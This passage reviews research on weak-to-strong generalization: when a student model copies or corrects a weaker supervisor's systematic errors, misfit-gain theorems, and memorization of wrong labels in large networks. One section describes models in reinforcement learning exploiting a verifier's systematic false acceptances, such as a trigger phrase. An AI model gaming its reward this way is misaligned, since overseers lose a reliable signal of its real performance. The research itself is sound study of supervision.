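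Experimenters could also remove the examples on which the supervisor is likely to be wrong. Many supervisors do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so one way to do this is to keep only the easy ones. Burns and colleagues tested a best case of this in chess by fine-tuning models on easy puzzles with entirely correct labels. The models did well on the average puzzle, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Filtering can remove the systematic errors, but it also removes the examples that would have taught the student about hard cases.

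### What earlier research on label noise found

The idea that neural networks can learn despite random errors is older than weak-to-strong training. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added increasing numbers of randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one.

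Networks needed more data when the labels were noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also made one wrong label more common than the others. Accuracy hardly changed until that label was nearly as common as the right one, as expected from the statistics. But the errors were still random among images of the same digit. They did not depend on anything else about the image, such as messy handwriting, so the network had no way to single out the images with wrong labels.

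Annotators' errors often depend on how hard the example is, as Cheng, Zhu and colleagues pointed out in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), but most of the literature assumed that errors were independent of the input. A survey from the same year, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, describes a statistical test that rejected this assumption for Clothing1M, a widely used set of clothing images with real labelling errors.

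*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared the two kinds of noise more directly by collecting new human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. People tended to confuse images with similar features. There was a large performance gap between models trained on these labels and models trained on artificially noisy ones, and the two groups memorized the training examples differently. So results from random flips are a poor guide to how well a student will learn from human labels.

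Research on supervising AI has come to treat random and systematic errors separately. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses methods in which people judge small parts of a larger problem. Asking a person enough times can deal with random variation in their answers, but a person who is systematically wrong will give the same wrong answer again, so the method needs some other protection. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues identify human evaluators' biases as one likely source of systematic mistakes when people check the work of more capable models.

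### Networks that reproduce the rate of error

So far the student has learned the majority answer for each kind of input, but real networks don't always do this. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) turned CIFAR-10 into a two-way task, animal or object, and relabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. Cats are a tenth of the images, so only 3% of the labels were wrong. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones.

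On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and rarely made this mistake with other animals. Nobody had told it which images were cats, but it had to recognize them as a group to make the mistake at that rate only on cats.

Under the majority rule, the student would have called every cat an animal, which was the best strategy because 70% of the cats had the right label. In a related experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of one category that carried a particular wrong label from 0 to 100%. A student that learned the majority answer would make no mistakes below 50% and mislabel the whole category above it. Instead, the network's error rate on new images rose steadily and stayed close to the share of wrong labels in training. Decision trees and other kinds of model behaved similarly.

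The effect depended on what the model could distinguish. A simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs did not confine its errors to cats. Nakkiran and Bansal call a way of sorting inputs into groups a distinguishable feature for a type of model if a model of that type, trained on the same number of examples with the groups as labels, can sort new inputs correctly with high probability. They conjectured that a model that fits all its training labels will reproduce the mix of labels within every distinguishable group.

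An experimenter could run the same test on a weak supervisor by marking its answers right or wrong against some ground truth, then training the student to predict the marks on new inputs. If the student can predict them, the errors are systematic for that student. If it can't, they may still be systematic for a larger student or one with more data.

The cat experiment also shows that the error-copying rate can be low even when a student inherits its supervisor's whole error rate on one kind of input. Suppose the supervisor and the student are each wrong on 30% of cats, independently of each other. Both are then wrong on only 9% of cats, so the student repeats only 30% of the supervisor's cat mistakes. Comparing their error rates on each kind of input would reveal the inherited error rate.

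These results seem to conflict with the 91% on MNIST, but the training was different. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images with contradictory labels, and no network can fit two labels for the same image. Repetition explains at most part of the difference, because they got nearly the same accuracy in a smaller test with distinct images. Whether training continues until the network fits every label probably matters more. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, the network had fitted less of the noise and reproduced less of it on new images. Combining the votes of several separately trained networks also brought the answers closer to the majority rule.

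A student that fits its weak labels perfectly doesn't always repeat their errors on new inputs. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a strong student with only 75 weak labels fitted all of them and stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy on new inputs. With 2,000 labels it became more accurate than its supervisor, which the paper attributes to benign overfitting, where a model fits wrong labels without much harm to its predictions on other inputs. With 20,000 labels it improved early in training and then got worse. Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture is therefore best read as describing many common cases. They proved it, under mild conditions, only for a very simple method that gives each new input the label of the most similar training example.

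In the theoretical linear models of *Accuracy Is Not Value* and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (both 2026), which errors a student copies also depends on the student. It copies errors in the directions it can learn and filters out or weakens the others.

### When training lets the student seek out the errors

In all these experiments the training inputs were fixed, so a systematic error on 1% of them could affect only that 1%. Reinforcement learning removes this limit because the model produces its own training examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes answers and an automatic verifier rewards those it marks correct. The verifier replaces the weak supervisor and also makes mistakes.

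Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier, so learning is slower, but correct answers still earn more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, gives the general rule that random errors multiply the difference by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or 1 − 2*r* when both rates equal *r*. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, modelled errors this way and developed two corrections based on the error rates. Both improved reasoning under artificial noise and with a real, imperfect verifier.

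Systematic errors are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of the model's early answers happen to contain it. Those answers always earn the reward, so training makes the phrase more common, and the error soon affects far more than 1% of answers. *Checking the Checkers* calls a false acceptance exploitable when the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The model can't learn to exploit random errors in this way because nothing in the answer consistently triggers them.

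*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) argues that earlier reassuring conclusions about noisy verifiers relied mainly on randomly flipped verdicts. Its experiments added simple trigger patterns to an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems, which made it wrongly accept or reject matching answers. Depending on the pattern, training was merely slower, levelled off below the accuracy it should have reached, or collapsed.

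## Which part of a supervisor's error reaches the student

A student that cannot tell chemistry questions from other questions cannot learn to get only the chemistry questions wrong. Several theoretical papers build on this kind of observation to calculate which part of a supervisor's error passes to the student. The calculation is easiest when the answers are numbers, such as essay marks, and the error is measured as squared error, the average squared difference between an answer and the correct one.

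Suppose the correct mark depends only on an essay's quality. The supervisor judges quality perfectly, but it adds 1 mark for long essays, takes off 1 for short ones, adds 2 for neat handwriting and takes off 2 for messy. Half the essays are long, half are neat, and length, handwriting and quality are unrelated. The supervisor's marks are then wrong by +3, +1, −1 or −3, equally often, so its average squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Length accounts for 1 of this and handwriting for 4.

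Now suppose the student reads typed copies, so it can use quality and length but not handwriting. Among long essays of the same quality, half the labels are 3 marks too high and half are 1 too low. The student has to give all these essays the same mark, and its loss is lowest at the average label, which is 1 too high. For short essays, the average label is 1 too low. The student therefore learns all of the supervisor's error about length and none of its error about handwriting, and its squared error is 1.

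Students that can use different features inherit different parts of the error. The last column gives the misfit, measured here as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels.

| What the student can use | Error it inherits | Student's squared error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and length | Length | 1 | 4 |
| Quality and handwriting | Handwriting | 4 | 1 |
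| Quality, length and handwriting | Both | 5 | 0 |
| Quality only | Neither | 0 | 5 |

The student that can use all three features reproduces the labels exactly and gains nothing, much like the students in the 2023 experiment on science questions.

### Why the gain equals the misfit

In every row of the table, the student's error and the misfit add up to the supervisor's error of 5. We can see why by treating each way of marking essays as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their marks. If the student computes a weighted sum of fixed features, the ways of marking it can represent form a flat subspace, like a plane in a room.

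Let *f* be the correct function and *g* = *f* + *e* the supervisor's, where *e* is the supervisor's error. With unlimited weak labels, minimizing squared loss takes the student to the point in its subspace closest to *g*. This point is the perpendicular projection of *g*, written *Pg*. If the correct function lies in the subspace, projecting it changes nothing, so *Pf* = *f* and

$$Pg = Pf + Pe = f + Pe$$

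The student's error is *Pe*, the component of the supervisor's error inside the subspace. The remaining component, *e* − *Pe*, is perpendicular to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\underbrace{\|e\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} = \underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} + \underbrace{\|e-Pe\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}$$

The last term is the misfit because *g* − *Pg* = *e* − *Pe*. Subtracting the student's error from both sides shows that the gain, measured in squared error, equals the misfit.

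Once the subspace contains the correct function, enlarging it can only make the student copy more of the supervisor's error, so the ideal student in this calculation can represent the correct function and as little else as possible.

A student can copy part of an error without detecting its cause. Suppose that 75% of long essays are neat and 75% of short ones are messy. The supervisor's squared error is now 7, because its two errors are often in the same direction. Among long essays of the same quality, three quarters of the labels are 3 too high and a quarter are 1 too low, so the average is 2 too high. The student that reads typed copies now overmarks long essays by 2 and undermarks short ones by 2, so its squared error is 4. It has learned part of the handwriting error through length, because long essays are usually neat and short ones are usually messy.

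### Students that are not flat subspaces

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the inequality introduced earlier holds without its remainder ε for any convex class of students, not only flat subspaces. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. The student's error is then at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, provided the correct function is in the class. The supervisor can be any function. The proof uses a triangle with corners at the correct function, the supervisor and the trained student. Because the class is convex, it contains the line between the student and the correct function. If the angle at the student's corner were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that line would bring the student closer to the supervisor. But training has already found the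 closest point in the class, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. The square of the side opposite such an angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the inequality.

The gain can be larger than the misfit when the class has a boundary. Suppose the student that reads typed copies can add or subtract at most half a mark for length. It uses the full half mark, so its error is 0.25 and its misfit is 4.25. The inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 0.75.

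Charikar and colleagues also proved a version in which the student's class only comes close to the correct function and the number of labels is limited. This version adds two kinds of remainder, both of which are upper limits. One grows with the square root of the class's smallest possible error, so an error of 0.01 could add something on the order of 0.1. The other shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many labels.

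To test the theory, Charikar and colleagues predicted physical properties of molecules. They used a 12-layer pretrained model as the student and two-layer models as supervisors, and trained only a final linear layer on each. The gain followed the misfit closely but not exactly. For one property, they reported results with eight supervisors. The theory's predicted error for each student was the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The students' actual errors were between 1.07 and 1.24, and each was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than predicted. The student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

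Misfit can also measure how much accuracy a student loses. When Charikar and colleagues gave two simulated networks much less pretraining data, the smaller network developed better features. The larger network, trained on the smaller one's labels, then lost accuracy as its misfit grew. In this theory, a student's strength therefore depends on the quality of its features rather than its size.

### From squared error to classification

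Language models usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to a family of error measures called Bregman divergences, for which a version of Pythagoras' theorem also holds. One of them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities of "yes":

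$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If *p* comes from the labels and *q* from the student, this differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the student can't change.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the usual way of training on weak labels, because ordinary training minimizes *D*(supervisor ‖ student) and the theorem applies to *D*(student ‖ supervisor). The order can change the student's answer. Suppose a student has to give the same probability to three questions that the supervisor labelled 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives the average, 0.60, so the student answers "yes". The reversed loss averages the log-odds instead and gives about 0.48, so the student answers "no", because the single very confident label outweighs the other two.

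The result also requires a convex class of functions, and linear layers that output probabilities don't form one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju got around this by averaging the outputs of *k* such layers, which leaves a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*. They used 100 layers in their main experiments.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the supervisor and three larger versions of it as students. On all four text datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. But the gain was smaller than the misfit, partly because even students trained on ground truth could not fit the correct answers exactly. When the researchers scored everything against the predictions of the best student trained on ground truth, a target that meets the theorem's assumption by construction, the gain and misfit agreed more closely. The theorem's guarantee is about loss, so a student could satisfy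 it without getting more answers right.

### Mistakes that would cost the student correct answers

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different account, which applies directly to right and wrong answers and doesn't need a convex class. In this account, a student corrects a mistake when it can't fit that mistake without making others.

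Suppose the supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels five paraphrases of it. A student that gives the same answer to all six would contradict five correct labels if it copied the mistake, so training favours the right answer. If the supervisor mislabels all six, none of these labels trains the student to give the right answer.

The theorem's two assumptions concern robustness and expansion. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to that input and its neighbours, such as paraphrases. Expansion, *c*, describes how closely correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs mix. The expansion condition applies to any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled inputs on which the student could be right. If the group makes up a share *s* of all correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include more than a share *cs* of the mislabelled ones.

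Let α be the supervisor's error rate on inputs with a given true answer, and *d* the share of those labels that the student disagrees with. For a student that is robust everywhere, and whose disagreement isn't too large, the theorem gives

$$\text{student's error rate} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

If α and *d* are both 0.2 and *c* is 1, the student is wrong at most 10% of the time, which is half its supervisor's error rate. If *c* is 0.5, the limit is 25%, which is higher than the supervisor's 20% and so doesn't guarantee any improvement. Without the two assumptions, the limit would be α + *d*, or 40%.

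Lang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a supervisor that follows two rules, labelling a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly using those two words, so it copies every mistake. A linear classifier that uses features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, can't easily fit the labels this way.

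In a test with SentenceBERT features, the results differed sharply depending on the text's true label. For one label, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%. For the other, the error rates were 33% and 35%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the first label, where the student improved on the supervisor, and 0.50 for the second, where it did not. This fits the theory, though two cases are little evidence.

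The unsuccessful student disagreed with 29% of the weak labels, so it was not simply imitating its supervisor. These rates imply that for every 100 texts, the student corrected about 13 or 14 of the supervisor's 33 mistakes and got wrong about 15 or 16 that the supervisor had right. These counts are approximate because Lang and colleagues report the worst of five runs for each figure, and the worst run may not be the same one each time.

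The condition is hard to use for predicting copying in advance. Measuring expansion requires ground truth to identify which weak labels are wrong. Finding the group of inputs with the lowest expansion is also computationally intractable, so the researchers used a randomized search that may have missed it.

### Why a more accurate supervisor can be worse for the student

If one supervisor has a squared error of 9, of which the student can represent only 1, and another has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent, their students have errors of 1 and 4. Giving more weight to the more accurate of several supervisors can therefore mean relying most on the labels that produce the worst students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the resulting student's avoidable error can be arbitrarily many times that of a student trained with the best possible weighting.

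Its smallest example has two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A student can do worse than its supervisor if part of the correct function lies outside its subspace. Let *A* be the squared size of the missing part, which is also the lowest error the student could reach with ground truth. Then

$$\text{student's error} = A + \|Pe\|^2$$

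$$\text{gain} = \|e-Pe\|^2 - A$$

Suppose the correct mark in the essay example also depends on diagrams, which the supervisor judges correctly but neither of two students can see, and that *A* is 2. The student that inherits the length error then has a squared error of 1 + 2 = 3, and the student that inherits the handwriting error has a squared error of 4 + 2 = 6.

The misfit no longer equals the gain here, because the student also discards some of what the supervisor got right. Agreement alone therefore can't show whether a student improved. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves this with an example in which the inputs have three unrelated properties, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't use *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*, and its misfit is 1.

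| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The student has dropped something the supervisor got right if the correct answer contains +*v*, and a mistake if it contains −*v*. A method that uses no correct answers behaves the same in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helped, however much unlabelled data it has.

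In the same linear setting, a limited number of correct answers can be enough to choose among supervisors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on how many features the student has. This is encouraging for anyone who can check a small sample of the work, though the result assumes the sample resembles the rest.

### Copying as a matter of degree

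Even when the student can represent an error, it may copy only part of it. Gradient descent trains the student in many small steps, and the student learns some patterns much faster than others. For a linear student, each pattern has its own rate. If each step closes 10% of the remaining gap to the supervisor's coefficient, the student has copied 99.5% of that coefficient after 50 steps. If each step closes only 0.1%, the student has copied about 5%.

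*What Makes a Strong Model?* analyses a linear student that goes through the data once. The student first learns the patterns along which its features vary most. The paper's error bound counts the supervisor's error in full on patterns the student has learned, and multiplies that error by a small factor on the other patterns. The factor depends on where one draws the line between learned and unlearned patterns. It might be 4%, for example, and a smaller factor requires counting more patterns as learned.

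The paper's proof that the student improves assumes that the correct function consists entirely of patterns among the easiest to learn, so that slow learning suppresses mistakes rather than knowledge. It also assumes that both models can represent the correct function, so the supervisor's errors come from the randomness of its limited training data rather than from a lasting blind spot. This is a favourable case, since lasting blind spots are the main worry with human supervisors.

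The paper also considers a supervisor that does have a blind spot. Suppose the correct mark depends partly on originality, which the student could detect but the supervisor ignores. The weak labels don't reflect originality, so even with unlimited labels the student learns to ignore it too. If omitting originality adds a squared error of 2 to the supervisor's marks, the student inherits all of it. Geometrically, the omission is an error inside the student's subspace.

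### Training the supervisor on the student's mistakes

More labels from the same supervisor don't remove an error of this kind. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves this for a supervisor that smooths its predictions too much. The paper constructs a family of problems in which a student that imitates the supervisor keeps a substantial error for some true functions, no matter how much data there is or how the student is tuned. The proof doesn't show that this happens with every biased supervisor.

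In their alternative procedure, the supervisor predicts the student's errors instead of the answers:

1. Compare the student's current answers with the correct ones on a set of labelled inputs.
2. Train the supervisor to predict the differences.
3. Apply the supervisor to new inputs and use its predictions to correct the student there.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the correct answer is 10, and the supervisor always outputs half of whatever it is trained to predict. A student that imitates it learns 5 and stays there. With the new procedure, the supervisor predicts the student's remaining error instead. A student that starts at 0 is 10 too low, so the supervisor outputs 5 and the student moves to 5. The student is now 5 too low, so the supervisor outputs 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The supervisor is as biased as before, but its bias now applies to a shrinking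 error. If it output zero every time, as it would for something it can't represent at all, the student would never improve.

In the problems they constructed, this procedure's error falls towards zero as the labelled data grows, at the fastest rate any method could achieve, up to a constant factor. In one such case, a thousand times as much data reduces the bound on the error to a hundredth of its size. But the procedure requires correct answers for the labelled inputs. This is a large requirement, because in the standard weak-to-strong experiment the only correct answers available for training are the ones that trained the supervisor. Using the method with human supervisors would also require them to learn from the student's errors in each round.

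### Students that change their own features

Most of these results apply to students with fixed features, but fine-tuning a whole language model changes its features. Suppose the student reads scanned essays, and its pretrained features don't represent handwriting. With fixed features, the student learns the supervisor's error about length and has a squared error of 1 and a misfit of 4. If training can also change the features, the student can reduce its loss by learning to detect handwriting, which raises its squared error to 5.

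Charikar and colleagues' theorems don't cover non-convex classes, but they report that experiments with such classes gave qualitatively similar results. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained only final layers, which they give as one reason their accuracies on text were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole models. *Accuracy Is Not Value* excludes nonlinear fine-tuning from its theorems. The theorems rely on the fact that training a linear student on a mixture of two supervisors' labels produces the same mixture of the two students that the supervisors would train separately. This no longer holds when training changes the features.

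*What Makes a Strong Model?* defends the linear approach more directly. Very wide neural networks can behave during training like linear models with fixed features, and the paper cites work from 2023 in which a similar approximation described the fine-tuning of large language models. So the theory may apply to fine-tuning, but with a much larger subspace, because the approximating model has a coefficient for every parameter of the network, not just for the features in its last layer. There are usually far more parameters than training examples, so such a student can generally fit any labels on its training inputs, including wrong ones. It would then filter out errors only by learning them slowly or through how it generalizes to new inputs.

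Some direct evidence comes from networks that learn their own features. Yamamoto and Wainwright trained neural networks with a single hidden layer, giving the supervisor only two hidden units to make it strongly biased. As the amount of labelled data grew, students that imitated the supervisor levelled off at a substantially higher error, while students trained on the supervisor's estimates of their errors kept improving. This suggests that an inherited error can persist when the features are trainable, but these networks were tiny and had no pretraining to favour the correct answer.

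## Why larger networks fit wrong labels faster and more completely

A large network can usually fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. This surprised researchers, who had generally assumed that a network that does well on new data must be too simple, or too restricted by its training, to fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. It fitted all the labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about what guessing gives with ten categories. The same network reached 86% when trained on the correct labels.

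*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* also reports this test on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, even with training settings that had not been adjusted for them. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version closer to training on weak labels, in which they randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, and their error on new images rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were randomized. They were both learning from the correct labels and memorizing the wrong ones. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, networks that could only compute simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels, so such a limit can't explain why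 the networks in the experiment succeed on ordinary data.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize. The researchers trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, it classified many images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, which suggests that some images fit patterns the network learns early. With random data, its accuracy varied much less from image to image. When the researchers randomized 20% to 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, which is one reason to stop training early.

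Another experiment tested how network size affects training time, using 50,000 images, some of them replaced with random pixels. Networks with more hidden units needed fewer passes through the data to fit every example. With real images this benefit levelled off sooner, so the extra size helped most with examples that had no pattern to learn.

### Memorization in larger language models

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to memorize 90% of it. They also memorized more before their predictions on new text began to get worse.

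The one exception was when models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Small models reached thresholds of up to about 60% of the text faster, and large models reached the higher thresholds faster.

This measure counts any correct prediction as memorized, including words a good model could guess without having seen the passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used a stricter test. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. From 125 million to 6 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages the model reproduced.

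To test whether the larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the share did not rise with model size the way it did for GPT-Neo. The 40% isn't typical of the training data, because the researchers chose many passages that occurred in it repeatedly. Models rarely reproduced text that had occurred only a few times.

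Very large models need far less repetition to memorize text. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained existing models further on a set of documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the documents on average, while two Llama models with 70 billion had memorized 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion parameters memorized more slowly than the 70-billion models, probably because all sizes used the same training settings.

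### Models trained on wrong labels

These language models memorized real text. Fewer studies measure how size affects memorization of wrong answers, and most of those use small networks. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They replaced a chosen share of the training answers with random wrong ones. Larger networks memorized faster, and beyond a certain size they fitted all the wrong answers.

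*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar effect in small transformers, the type of network used for language models. A model with four layers of width 256 memorized every wrong answer in an addition task, but one with eight layers of width 128 did not. The paper attributes this to width, but the wider model also has roughly twice as many parameters in its layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of size.

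For pretrained language models, the evidence is less direct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped a share of the labels on positive and negative reviews, fine-tuned three models on them, and measured their accuracy:

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
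| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the largest model lost the least accuracy and the middle one lost the most, so there is no simple trend with size. The models come from different families, and the researchers trained all of GPT-2's parameters but only a small added set in the other two. The results are also erratic. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task it scored 52 at 30% and 74 at 40%. Test accuracy doesn't show how many flipped labels each model memorized.

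*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares model sizes more cleanly, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, though it doesn't use wrong labels. The larger models generally performed better on the test. But after too much training, they gave the text of the test solutions a lower probability than the smaller models did, which the paper treats as a sign of excessive memorization.

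### Why size helps

Counting parameters explains why a perfect fit is possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels on *n* distinct inputs, each described by *d* numbers. The construction is simple:

1. Combine the *d* numbers of each input into a single score, using weights that give every input a different score. This takes *d* parameters.
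2. Sort the inputs by score and assign each one a hidden unit that switches on just below its score. The switching points take *n* parameters.
3. Go through the inputs from lowest to highest, choosing the output weight of each unit so that the network gives that input its label. Units that switch on later can't disturb the labels already fitted. This takes another *n* parameters.

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth as many as in the network used for the paper's main experiment.

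Spare parameters alone don't explain why larger models fit wrong labels sooner. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, more than 2,000 times the number of weak labels in the 2023 chess experiment. If nothing else mattered, it would already have far more than it needed.

Features that distinguish a mislabelled example from similar ones are a more likely reason. Suppose a linear student gives input *x* the score *w*·φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) lists the input's features and *w* their coefficients. With squared loss, one training step on *x*, with label *y* and step size η, changes the student's score on any input *x*′ by

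$$\eta\,\bigl(y - w\cdot\varphi(x)\bigr)\;\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$$

The last product is large when the two inputs share many features. Suppose 100 similar film reviews are all positive, but one is labelled negative. A student that represents all 100 identically can't fit the wrong label, as with the earlier review and its paraphrases. If each review also has features of its own, the student can fit the wrong label by changing the coefficients on the mislabelled review's unique features, leaving the shared coefficients almost unchanged. The other reviews don't affect the coefficients on those unique features.

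How long the student takes to fit a wrong label depends on how strong the features it can use are. If they close 1% of the remaining gap to the wrong label in each pass, the student's answer flips after about 69 passes, when it has crossed half the original gap. If they close 10%, it flips after seven. A larger pretrained model probably represents each text in more detail and so has more features to use.

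Tirumala and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. When they put a unique document number in front of every training passage, their smallest model memorized the text faster. Adding the numbers to the model's vocabulary without using them also helped, but less. In ordinary text, models memorized nouns and numbers first, and these often identify a particular passage.

The same formula suggests why a larger model may make more progress per step. On the training example itself, the product is φ(*x*)·φ(*x*), the sum of the squared features. Unless the designer scales the features down, adding more of them increases this sum, so a step of the same size moves the score further. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorized faster even at the same learning rate, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They left the cause open.

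A wrong label can also change the student's weights more than a correct one. The factor *y* − *w*·φ(*x*) is the distance between the label and the student's current score, and once the student has learned some of the real pattern, this distance is larger for wrong labels. Liu and Lu give a similar explanation for why accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones in their networks, a result that seems to contradict Arpit and colleagues. They found the same order early in training on handwritten digits. Both experiments used the whole training set at every step, which is unusual in practice.

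### A memorized label and a learned error rule

If the student fits the negative label using features found only in that one review, it still classifies a new review as positive, because the new review lacks those features. The memorized label affects the student's predictions only for the original review and perhaps a few that closely resemble it.

The student fits wrong labels much faster if they have something in common. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 reviews, all of them sarcastic, and the student has a feature that detects sarcasm. In each pass, all 200 labels push the sarcasm coefficient in the same direction, while the features unique to each review get only one push. If a review's own features would close 0.1% of the gap between the student's output and the wrong label per pass, an equally strong sarcasm feature would close about 20%. The student's answers would then switch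 to the wrong labels after about four passes instead of about 700, and the student would mislabel new sarcastic reviews as well.

Both students can fit every wrong label, so they could look identical in training. On new inputs, the student that learned the error rule repeats the supervisor's mistakes, while the student that memorized its labels makes those mistakes only about as often as it would have without the wrong labels.

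*Memorization in image classification* (2026) tested how memorizing random labels affects a network's answers on new images. Several networks perfectly memorized the same random labels, so they agreed on all the training images, but their answers on new images still differed substantially. If they had learned a common rule from the labels, they should have agreed on the new images too.

Memorization can still make a student less accurate on new inputs, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. When many labels are wrong, a new input is likely to resemble a mislabelled example. In the review experiment above, Qwen2 scored 57.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped. Randomly reversing 40% of the answers from a model with Qwen2's usual accuracy of 94.4% would give a score of about 59%, so this student may have nearly reproduced the error rate of its labels. With 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, it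 did much better than this calculation predicts.

The flips had no pattern, so this loss of accuracy doesn't show the network copying systematic errors. Comparing the error-copying rate on training inputs with the rate on new inputs helps separate memorizing wrong labels from learning a rule that produces them, because memorization raises the rate mostly on training inputs, while learning the rule raises both rates.

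### How a perfect fit can be harmless

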